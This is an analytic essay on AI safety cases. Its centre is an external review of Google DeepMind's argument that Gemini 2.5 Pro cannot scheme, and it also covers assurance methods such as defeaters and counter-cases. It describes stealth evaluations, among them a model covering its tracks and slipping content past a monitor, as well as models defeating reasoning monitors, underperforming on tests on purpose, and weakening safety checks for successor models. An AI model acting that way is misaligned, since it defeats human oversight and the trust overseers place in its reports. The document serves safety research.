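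OpenAI's most recent proposal has the same difficulty. On 1 December, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits on capability. It would set the limits mainly by "perplexity", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words or word fragments, it is

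exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always spread its bets evenly over ten possibilities would have a perplexity of 10, and a better one would have a lower figure.

This threshold is about as exact as a threshold can be, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what "significant help" means. But it is only distantly related to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Somebody would need a theory linking the number to dangerous abilities and a way to confirm the number. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify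 them.

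## What did reviewers find in Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro?

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety claim with its supporting argument and tests, so outsiders could check much more of it than usual. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) argued that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm" even if the model were misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models they tested.

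Google DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to evade oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the model's ability to learn about itself and its surroundings and use that knowledge to pursue a goal. The second branch uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

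If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is

H ⊃ (S ∧ A), and (not S or not A), therefore not H

This is valid, and it lets two imperfect sets of tests support each other. An assessor who is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth, and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, would be 96% sure that it lacks at least one if the two doubts were independent. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests would mislead the assessor about both. If that were the only reason for doubt, the assessor would still be only 80% sure.

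### The tests

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, "cover your tracks", the model acts as a personal assistant with a secret instruction to make its user miss a meeting. It has to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and then remove the evidence from a log of its own actions. The models read the email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never replied to it or removed the evidence from the log. Human players always read, replied to and deleted the email, and often remembered to remove the evidence from the log.

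In a typical test of situational awareness, the model can finish its task only if it detects a restriction on itself, such as a cap on answer length, and changes its own settings to remove it. The test doesn't instruct the model to do this. The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did moderately well on stealth and poorly on situational awareness, with no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's capability threshold for undermining human control.

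Even 50 failures do not quite justify the words "could not". A model that succeeded at a task 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 13 chance of failing 50 times in a row, and a company that uses a model every day gives it far more than 50 attempts.

### What the claim left undefined

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the intended claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and, as Leveson recommends, tried to show that the system was unsafe. They praised the company for publishing the case and its tests, but could not work out several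 things that a claim has to specify.

Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. Another Google DeepMind paper defines it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and leaves society to decide which incidents those are. It may be reasonable for society to choose the threshold, but an assessor still needs one. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

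The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model X" meant the language model alone or also the software that lets it work as an agent, with its memory, tools and monitors. They drew up a plausible version of the whole system with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and review the results. By their account, the tests covered only one of these, the language model.

"Deployment Y" was an internal deployment, but the reviewers did not know whether it covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. An agent that can change an Android update poses very different risks from one that can edit research code.

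The case was meant to cover the tested models' immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers wanted to know what observation would make it stop applying sooner, because the company was working throughout that period to improve planning and creative problem-solving. Those skills make a model more useful but also better at stealth.

Finally, the reviewers could not establish which decision the case supported. Google DeepMind cited it in its published information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but may have intended it only as research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk when a model reaches them. So a model could cross one of these thresholds without breaking a stated limit.

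The uncertainty about the decision also affects how harshly to judge the case. The reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model. The case was unusually clear as a research sketch, with X and Y as blanks for others to fill in. The reviewers acknowledge that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### A broad claim above a narrow argument

Most of the paper is about severe harm "via scheming", meaning that the model covertly pursues its unintended goals. The top-level claim doesn't mention scheming, so someone who read only that claim might think it also covered accidents or misuse by criminals. The wording also differs in strength. The paper's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable", while the top-level claim uses "could not".

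The reviewers understood from Google DeepMind that the claim's breadth was intentional, though it looks like a drafting error. The company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned or scheming. The argument then makes sense, because people stop the model if it misbehaves openly, and it is not stealthy enough to succeed if it tries to misbehave secretly.

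However, the claim now depends on people stopping every open route to severe harm in time. The reviewers describe several ways this could go wrong. An agent could act faster than anyone can respond. A researcher could mistakenly give it a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. Or a coding agent that hides nothing could change a setting on a cloud service, a colleague could approve the change without seeing the danger, and the service could collapse under normal traffic.

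Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, that the supposed inability case was a control case, because it relied on safeguards around the model as well as on the model's limits. The difference matters to customers because they get the model but not Google's oversight.

The reviewers went too far in objecting that the words "even if misaligned" make the claim untestable. The stealth tests give a model a harmful aim and measure how far it gets, which roughly tests what a misaligned model could do. The result may be misleading if the model holds back, but that is a reason to doubt the test's accuracy, not to call the claim untestable.

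### How much do the test results support?

The reviewers weighed the evidence by comparing likelihoods, but gave their ratings in words because they thought the probabilities too subjective to publish:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on those tests. | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
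| The model fails the situational awareness tests. | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak |

Reviewers found moderate support mostly for claims about the tests, and weak support for the more useful claims about what the model could do in practice.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. It might acquire that understanding over weeks of use, from its instructions, its memory and the documents it reads, but the tests mostly lasted a single session.

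Such failures may be only weak evidence that a model lacks situational awareness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without it would do this badly 95% of the time, and a model with it would do so 60% of the time for the reasons just given. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so an assessor who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would end up only 61% sure that the model lacked situational awareness.

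The stealth tests were more varied, but the reviewers found only two of the five very informative. One was "cover your tracks", which combines several skills that a schemer would need. In the other, the model had to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. A long strategy game was less informative, because a model could lose it through bad planning. Another test gave some evidence of stealth ability, as models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers considered this a real route to sabotage, but thought the test measured persuasion as much as stealth.

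The reviewers proposed that the argument should have to show that the model lacks both abilities. This would answer the objection that one ability might be enough to cause harm, but it would require stronger evidence. Someone who is 80% confident that the model lacks each ability, with independent doubts about the two, can be only 64% confident that it lacks both, compared with 96% confident that it lacks at least one.

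### Do two software accidents refute the premise about oversight?

The argument that a schemer needs exceptional stealth relies on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." Phuong and colleagues described the evidence for this premise as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with how companies oversee their employees. They offered two counter-examples to the premise.

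On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

Under the reviewers' definition, Knight Capital does not refute the premise, because its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. It would count if the threshold were $100 million.

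The CrowdStrike outage almost certainly passes the threshold. The reviewers say it cost the UK alone "$2 billion or more", though the headline they cite gives £2.3 billion as the maximum estimate. Even if the British losses were much smaller, losses in other countries would add to them, because the outage was worldwide. People working under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm, so the premise is false if taken literally.

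But Phuong and colleagues probably had sabotage in mind, and nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause harm. An accident can weaken a claim about saboteurs without directly refuting it, because checks that miss a harmful mistake may also miss a deliberate copy of one. A saboteur can choose the most damaging mistake to copy, and needs to succeed only once. How much this matters depends on what the agent can access. An agent that could alter updates to Chrome or Android would have a similar opportunity to cause harm, while an agent confined to a research database might not. The counter-example is therefore hard to apply without knowing what "internal deployment" meant.

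The CrowdStrike example is a stronger objection to the top-level claim. Google DeepMind meant that claim to cover harm without scheming, so it has to cover accidental harm by an agent with access to important software. The stealth tests provide no evidence about that kind of harm.

The reviewers mention a better example for the premise about people only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing the positions of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader who had hidden unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. The reviewers group this case with the two accidents, but Kerviel deceived his employer for months, which is much closer to scheming. The bank had also failed to follow up dozens of alerts about his trading, which suggests that he succeeded without exceptional stealth. If so, a model might not need it either.

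### Google DeepMind's later approach

Google DeepMind has since given more attention to control. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. By April 2026, the *Frontier Safety Framework* included a "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness. The company released that version ten days before the date on the review, so it was not responding to the published review.

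Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google DeepMind published an "AI Control Roadmap" that treats its own agents as potential insider threats. This approach does not require proof that a model is incapable of scheming. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the company also analysed a million coding tasks and found that most of the problems it flagged came from overzealous agents rather than malicious intent. This finding supports the reviewers' concern about harm without scheming. It is weaker evidence that scheming is rare, because an agent that schemed successfully would not have been flagged.

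Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers a newer model, has a section on AI control that includes monitoring and prevention. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors. It can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a reason to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Mowshowitz quotes it rejecting sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently when it doesn't expect researchers to be watching, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

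### The claim with the blanks filled in

Barrett and colleagues tried out a more precise claim on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants its programmers to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. The claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The financial limit is lower than the review's $1 billion because a robot maker could not tell its customers that it is only concerned with accidents on that scale.

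This is much easier to assess than the original claim, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. They also count harm over the robots' whole life, while the claim is about harm in the next three months, so it is unclear whether an injury in the second year would count.

The probabilities do not yet add up either. The plan allows 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The scheming allowance has to cover both harmful robot code and direct attacks on the company's systems, but the draft assigns all of it to the robot code. For the direct attacks, it requires only "an acceptable residual risk", although the numbers were supposed to replace the word "acceptable". Barrett and colleagues present the case as unfinished and have changed the decision it supports from deploying the agent to funding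 more work on controls.

The table does the same for the original claim about internal use. It is only an illustration, and Google DeepMind has not made this claim.

| Component | Published version | Illustrative version |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI model X | The March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one named coding agent, with fixed tools, memory and permissions |
| Environment and users | Deployment Y, which is internal | 500 trained Google DeepMind researchers working on research code, with human review of every change and no access to the internet or to Google's products |
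| Property | Inability to cause severe harm | Freedom from severe harm through scheming |
| Harms | Severe harm, undefined | A single incident with more than 100 deaths, more than 1,000 injuries or more than $1 billion in losses |
| Threshold | None | A probability below 1 in 15,000 |
| Permitted uncertainty | "Almost certainly", in the abstract | At least 95% confidence that the probability is below the threshold |
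| Duration | About four months | The agent's actions in the four months from 1 June 2025, whenever the harm appears |
| Decision | Unclear | Whether to let those researchers use the agent |

Put together, the claim is: "We are at least 95% confident that the probability is below 1 in 15,000 that this agent, through scheming in the four months from 1 June 2025, will cause an incident of that size while those researchers use it under those conditions."

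The threshold comes from HSE's suggested limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more people, divided by three because the claim covers a third of a year. That limit covers accidents from all causes, so the threshold for scheming alone should arguably be lower. Somebody would also have to justify applying a guideline for industrial sites to an AI agent.

The sixteen published tests fall far short of supporting this figure. Most of the evidence would have to come from tests of the restrictions on the agent, such as attempts to reach Google's products from inside the research system. An incident of the stated size would be strong evidence against the claim, but withdrawing the claim should not depend on one. The company would already have reason to withdraw it if the logs showed that the agent had hidden a harmful change from a reviewer, even if nobody had been hurt.

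The illustrative claim leaves out:

- Harm without scheming, including mistakes like CrowdStrike's and the actions of overzealous agents.
- Misuse by people, including an employee who works together with a scheming model.
- Smaller incidents, such as a loss the size of Knight Capital's, even if there are many of them.
- Damage that is hard to count in deaths, injuries or dollars, such as mass surveillance.
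- Use by the rest of Google or by customers, and anything that happens during training or testing.
- Other versions of the model, and the same version with different tools or permissions.
- Harm by a later model that takes advantage of weaknesses this one left behind.

The last exclusion could be the most serious for a company that uses its models to help build and test their successors. The reviewers described how a model might make changes small enough to pass review, such as slightly loosening the scoring of a safety test or leaving a gap in a log. Harm would follow only when a more capable model passed the weakened test or found the gap, perhaps years later. They rated the plausibility of such routes to harm as low to moderate, but rising.

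## What keeps omitted hazards in view, and should the top claim stay broad?

The illustrative claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves out seven kinds of harm or use, and nobody can be sure those are the only ones. Authors and reviewers can look for others in several ways, each with a weakness.

### A side-claim that the list is complete

When an argument splits a claim across hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the engineers have identified every hazard and considered them all, individually and in combination. Combinations matter because a depot vehicle might stop in time on wet grass or with a heavy load, but not with a heavy load on wet grass. Ten hazards make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the engineers need good reasons for ignoring most of these combinations.

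The usual evidence for this side-claim is that a competent team carefully applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the analysis by the method's track record, the reasons for trusting it and the team's diligence, rather than by the number of hazards found. An assessor at the depot could ask what the method had missed on earlier vehicles and whether anyone who works in the yard had taken part.

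All of this is evidence about the search for hazards, and it can't show that none remain to be found. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete. An argument over hazards therefore shows only that there are no known circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Adding an argument that the search method finds every hazard doesn't help, because that would require a list of all the ways the method could fail, and someone would have to show that this second list was complete.

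Engineers can estimate how many hazards they have missed in the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams look for hazards separately. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 hazards are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards, and the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. If only three hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100.

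The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. A small overlap between the teams' findings is still a useful warning that both may have missed hazards.

### Defeaters aimed at the narrowing itself

Unlike a general side-claim, a defeater can name a particular hazard, and reviewers can raise one directly against a concretion step. In the depot example, a reviewer might write, "A low collision rate does not make the vehicles acceptably safe, because loads can fall on people."

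Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out a procedure, which their software supports:

1. A reviewer attaches a doubt to some point in the argument. It can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top.
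2. Someone investigates, and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a definite counter-claim with its own argument and evidence.
3. If the counter-claim is true, the developers have to repair the flaw or accept it as a small residual risk. If it is false, they can keep the rebuttal on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

Even a true defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. If loads can fall from the vehicles, a low collision rate isn't enough to establish safety, but the loads might be so light that the vehicles are acceptably safe anyway.

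The software passes doubt only upwards. Bloomfield and colleagues say that doubt about a concretion step near the top should arguably spread downwards too, because everything below it may be establishing the wrong claim. They leave this to human judgment, since a program cannot work out which parts need to change. The software would therefore still show the depot's braking tests as sound support for the collision claim, even if that claim were a poor measure of safety.

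In the software, a step also counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred this to a box that reviewers tick once they are satisfied, because defeaters record the reasons for a doubt. But it means that a step six experts read and silently accepted looks the same as one that nobody read. The depot could avoid this by requiring at least one recorded attempt to defeat each concretion step.

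Reviewers need sources of defeaters. Because Assurance 2.0 has only five kinds of step, they can draw up standard doubts for each kind. For concretion, they could start with where hazards tend to be omitted, such as at the system boundary or over time. Another source is a standard that the main argument doesn't rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone whose developers check their safety argument against a separate aviation standard. Each objective the argument has not met becomes a defeater, so the developers can draw on hazards that other people identified.

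It isn't clear how good reviewers are at finding defeaters. In the 2025 version of their paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the explicit use of defeaters is new and that the best ways to propose and manage them need further evaluation. The number of defeaters a team has resolved is a poor measure, because the team can raise it with trivial variations. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, there is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

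In the review of the Gemini safety case, six people spent about four person-months on one argument, but nobody knows how many gaps they missed. Researchers could estimate how well reviewers find gaps by deleting a few known hazards from a copy of a safety case and counting how many the reviewers notice are missing.

### Two ways to put back a missing condition

Suppose a defeater succeeds because a reviewer of the imaginary reactor shows that the list of initiating events leaves out ruptured steam generator tubes. The engineers now need a further claim, M, that the system responds reliably enough to ruptured tubes. They can add M below the existing argument or above it, as with the depot's night driving.

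**Below the existing argument**

- C: The risk of a failed shutdown is acceptable.
  - S*: The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴ for all events, including ruptured tubes.
    - S: The pfd is low enough for the events on the old list.
    - M: The system responds reliably enough to ruptured tubes.

**Above the existing argument**

- C: The risk of a failed shutdown is acceptable.
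  - C′: The risk is acceptable for events other than ruptured tubes.
    - S: The pfd is low enough for the events on the old list.
  - M: The system responds reliably enough to ruptured tubes.

With W as the side-claim of the old concretion step, the second repair has the logical form

(W ∧ S) ⊃ C′, and (C′ ∧ M) ⊃ C

The old argument now stops at C′. Adding M above it amounts to admitting that it proved only a weaker claim, because M would be unnecessary if the old argument had established C. Bloomfield and Rushby say that authors who choose this repair must recognise that. The advantage is that assessors who have already reviewed the old case have less to reread. With the first repair, C stays directly above the concretion step, so a reader who looks only at the top of the case might not notice that anything was wrong.

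Whichever repair they choose, the engineers have to check that the overall pfd stays within the limit. Suppose ruptured tubes cause 1% of demands, and new tests show a pfd of at most one in 100 for them. Ruptured tubes alone could then add 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴, to the overall pfd, which is the entire limit. If the pfd for the other events is also at the limit, the total is almost 2 × 10⁻⁴. The step that combines C′ with M therefore needs a side-claim that the two risks are acceptable together.

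### Counter-cases

In a counter-case, the developers put the claim "The vehicles are not acceptably safe" at the top and divide it into possible reasons: the vehicles hit people, drop their loads or catch fire. They then try to refute each reason with evidence. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein call this method eliminative argumentation. It goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby report that engineers have applied the method successfully to real systems, and cite work on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

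Counter-cases can also be small. A developer struggling to support a claim can learn something by trying to prove the opposite. If assessors and developers disagree about a defeater, each side can write out its own argument, and a third person can compare the two.

In logic, a counter-case has the same gap as an ordinary case. Let U stand for "the vehicles are unsafe" and H₁ to Hₙ for the listed reasons. The counter-case assumes that

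U ⊃ (H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ … ∨ Hₙ)

where ∨ means "or". This is equivalent to saying that if none of the listed reasons holds, the vehicles are not unsafe, and an ordinary argument over hazards has to assume the same thing. If counter-cases find more hazards, it is because of how people work. Somebody whose job is to find a way for the vehicles to hurt people will probably look in places that somebody defending the vehicles would not.

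When a team attacks a safety case and finds no omitted hazard, how reassuring that is depends on how good the team is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the case omits a serious hazard. If a skilled team that would find such a hazard 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 23%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%. An assessor therefore needs to know how long the team had, what it had access to, and how well it has done on cases with known gaps.

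Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest in *Safety Cases* (2024) that regulators review "risk cases", separate documents that argue against a system, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But this history doesn't settle whether using both would work. A regulator with a week to decide might learn more from 20 pages by a capable opponent of the system than from another 200 by its developer.

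### Grading the doubts that remain

The developers will not be able to resolve every doubt. For each one that remains, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to consider how likely it is that they are wrong to tolerate it, and how bad the worst consequences would be. They sort the resulting risks into four grades, shown here with examples from the depot:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses too much risk, so the developers must deal with it | Nobody knows whether a vehicle can stop on the loading ramp |
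| Minor | One doubt is tolerable, but many together might not be | An engineer dismissed an automatic warning about the code and may have been mistaken |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is small enough to tolerate | There are ten such warnings |
| Negligible | Even many such doubts together pose little risk | There are 100 warnings about the layout of the code |

Minor doubts need counting because their risks add up. If each dismissed warning has a one in 1,000 chance of hiding a dangerous fault, ten of them together have about a 1% chance of hiding at least one, and 100 have almost a 10% chance.

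Bloomfield and Rushby also put an upper limit on the probability that the top claim C is false:

P(not C) ≤ P(a step is missing something) + P(some evidence misleads) + P(some reasoning does not apply here)

This limit holds only if the developers have identified all the remaining doubts. A hazard that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because they had developed more precise ways to calculate confidence. These newer methods also leave out any doubt that the developers haven't identified.

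They allow developers to accept some doubts that a step is incomplete, such as the possibility that three sensors might fail in a system designed to survive two failures. But they don't allow anyone to accept a suspicion that a step is wrong, meaning that the lower claims don't imply the upper one. If the depot's storekeeper suspects that collisions are the wrong measure of safety, the manufacturer has to investigate the objection and can't file it with the dismissed warnings.

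### An expiry condition and a signature

Something unforeseen can invalidate a safety case, so it helps to state in advance when the developer must review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example for an imaginary AI model, in which the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in "scaffolding", the software that helps a model carry out tasks. The developer also allows for some further training, measured as a share of the computation used in the original training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new case.

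The date and the amount of training are easy to check, but the improvement in prompting is a forecast. If somebody publishes a technique in March that gives a year's improvement at once, the case should lapse in March, even if its expiry date is nine months away. The developer would also have to repeat some of its tests regularly, using the best techniques available at the time.

Evaluators are another safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to finish with a written "sentencing statement", in which they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, or find the case insufficient to decide. They must then explain why others should trust their judgment by showing that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and have looked for doubts and considered their own biases. They also have to say what evidence could prove the claim wrong.

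The statement would be a good place to catch an omission. The depot's evaluator could restate the top claim in everyday English and list what it does not cover before looking at the manufacturer's list. Any difference between the two lists would need an explanation. But an evaluator who shares the manufacturer's blind spots could sign a statement with the same omissions in good faith, and a busy one could copy most of the statement from the last job. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still omitted hazards.

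### Where should the argument start?

The best reason for Bloomfield and Rushby's practice of starting with a general claim is that all these safeguards are easier to use when the argument shows where the narrowing took place. Suppose the manufacturer starts with "the vehicles are acceptably safe" and then narrows this to a collision rate. A reviewer who notices that loads can also fall on people can attach a defeater to the step between the two claims. If the manufacturer starts with the collision rate, the argument may be faultless, but it has no step where the reviewer can raise that objection.

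Bloomfield and Rushby think software cases have often set their top claim too low. Traditionally, it was that the software had no faults with respect to its critical requirements. People worked out separately what this meant for reliability in use, or left it unstated, because there was no good theory linking freedom from faults to reliability. Statisticians have now supplied one, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making reliability the top claim and including the link in the case.

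The danger of a broad top claim is that people quote it and forget the argument beneath it. An argument can have excellent evidence at the bottom and one weak judgment near the top, and still conclude that the system is "acceptably safe". A company that claims only a low collision rate at least can't mislead anyone about falling loads in this way.

Researchers who favour inability arguments start from what developers can support now. Testers can check whether a current model has certain dangerous capabilities, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable models. An inability argument can also cover hazards that nobody has listed. For example, a pocket calculator can't help anyone build a biological weapon by any method. This advantage shrinks when the developer divides "inability" into particular capabilities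 and tests for each one, because the argument then depends on a list.

The approach is broader than it sounds, because *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes. A developer must show that it followed its own framework and also justify the framework, by explaining why a model below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. In the example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, so an accident that killed 900 would not count. This narrowing happens in the example's definition of the objective, before the argument begins, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would make it a step in the argument, with a side-claim. The figures only illustrate the format, but a real developer who copied the format could easily leave the same narrowing out of its argument.

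An inability argument also works only until the model becomes capable of harm. *Safety Cases* sorts arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on arguing that safeguards would contain the model (control), that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe (deference). If the top claim were only "the model is incapable", developers would have to replace it once the model could do harm. They could keep "the model is acceptably safe" and put a new argument beneath it.

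Feakins and colleagues think developers should deal with hazards before making the safety argument. Developers would first define the system and its context and identify the hazards. They would then remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record what remains and who accepted it. They would repeat these steps from the model's design until its retirement. Feakins and colleagues also ask what happens to familiar hazards when a safety case covers only catastrophes. For example, they ask whether a model's pursuit of a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars, and who decides.

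A narrow claim can hide the side effects of a safety measure, as one of their examples shows. A model's training data includes information relevant to weapons, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adds another method because the first is imperfect. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. The person responsible for the risk may decide to accept this. A claim limited to weapons would count the refusals but omit any increase in sycophancy.

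But starting with hazards doesn't remove the need to narrow the claim. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of frontier AI should identify. Their own sample argument has the top-level goal that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but it covers only two of many hazardous events. Instead of a complete list, they propose revisiting the list regularly and logging what people decide. This is valuable as long as somebody acts on the log, which did not happen with the Nimrod.

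### Attack the claim, or just collect the evidence?

Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe also favours a broad top claim. Reviewers trying to refute "acceptably safe" can raise anything that might hurt someone, not just the collisions covered by "fewer than one collision per million kilometres". *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites her among critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review.

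With her approach, it is hard to know when to stop, because reviewers can always try one more attack. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest stopping when the developers have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. They call such a case "indefeasible". People applying this rule still have to judge which objections are credible, and few people would have thought of the missing alarms before the 737 MAX crashes.

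Greenblatt doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. In a Redwood Research blog post, he objects that writing them puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He prefers "risk reports", which collect the evidence about a model's dangers. One reader replied that changing the name would give researchers little reason to write more about extreme dangers than they already do. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies instead to "paper safety".

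Another of his posts, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, makes a more practical argument about future AI systems that outperform the best human experts. A convincing safety case for such a system would have to rule out scheming, which Greenblatt expects to be hard with known methods. The company would also need security that could withstand the most capable governments. He thinks no company is likely to achieve that within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity. If he is right, a company that has to produce a favourable safety case will be tempted to narrow its claim to one it can support.

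This is a good reason not to require a favourable conclusion, but a weaker reason not to require an argument. Somebody has to read the risk report and decide whether to release the model. Without a written argument, that person narrows the safety claim in their head, where nobody else can attach a defeater. A safety case can also reach an unfavourable conclusion, or no conclusion at all.

The second repair suggests a way to combine the two kinds of claim. The developer puts the broad claim at the top and treats the narrow one as a part of it. For a model that has passed only its cyber tests, the case might look like this:

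- The model is acceptably safe to release. **Unsupported**
  - It would not help non-experts to carry out serious cyberattacks. **Supported by tests**
  - It would not cause severe harm through scheming. **Unsupported**
  - Its smaller harms are acceptable, taken together. **Unsupported**
  - Side-claim: nothing else could make it unacceptable. **Unsupported**

The developer can publish its result about cyberattacks without suggesting that it has shown more. Critics can argue about the empty branches or say that a branch is missing. The side-claim will never be certain, but evidence of a serious search could support it.

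The disadvantage is that the top claim might remain unsupported for years while companies keep releasing models, and people might learn to ignore the label. To prevent that, whoever approves a release could be required to sign for each unsupported branch separately and give a reason for releasing the model anyway.
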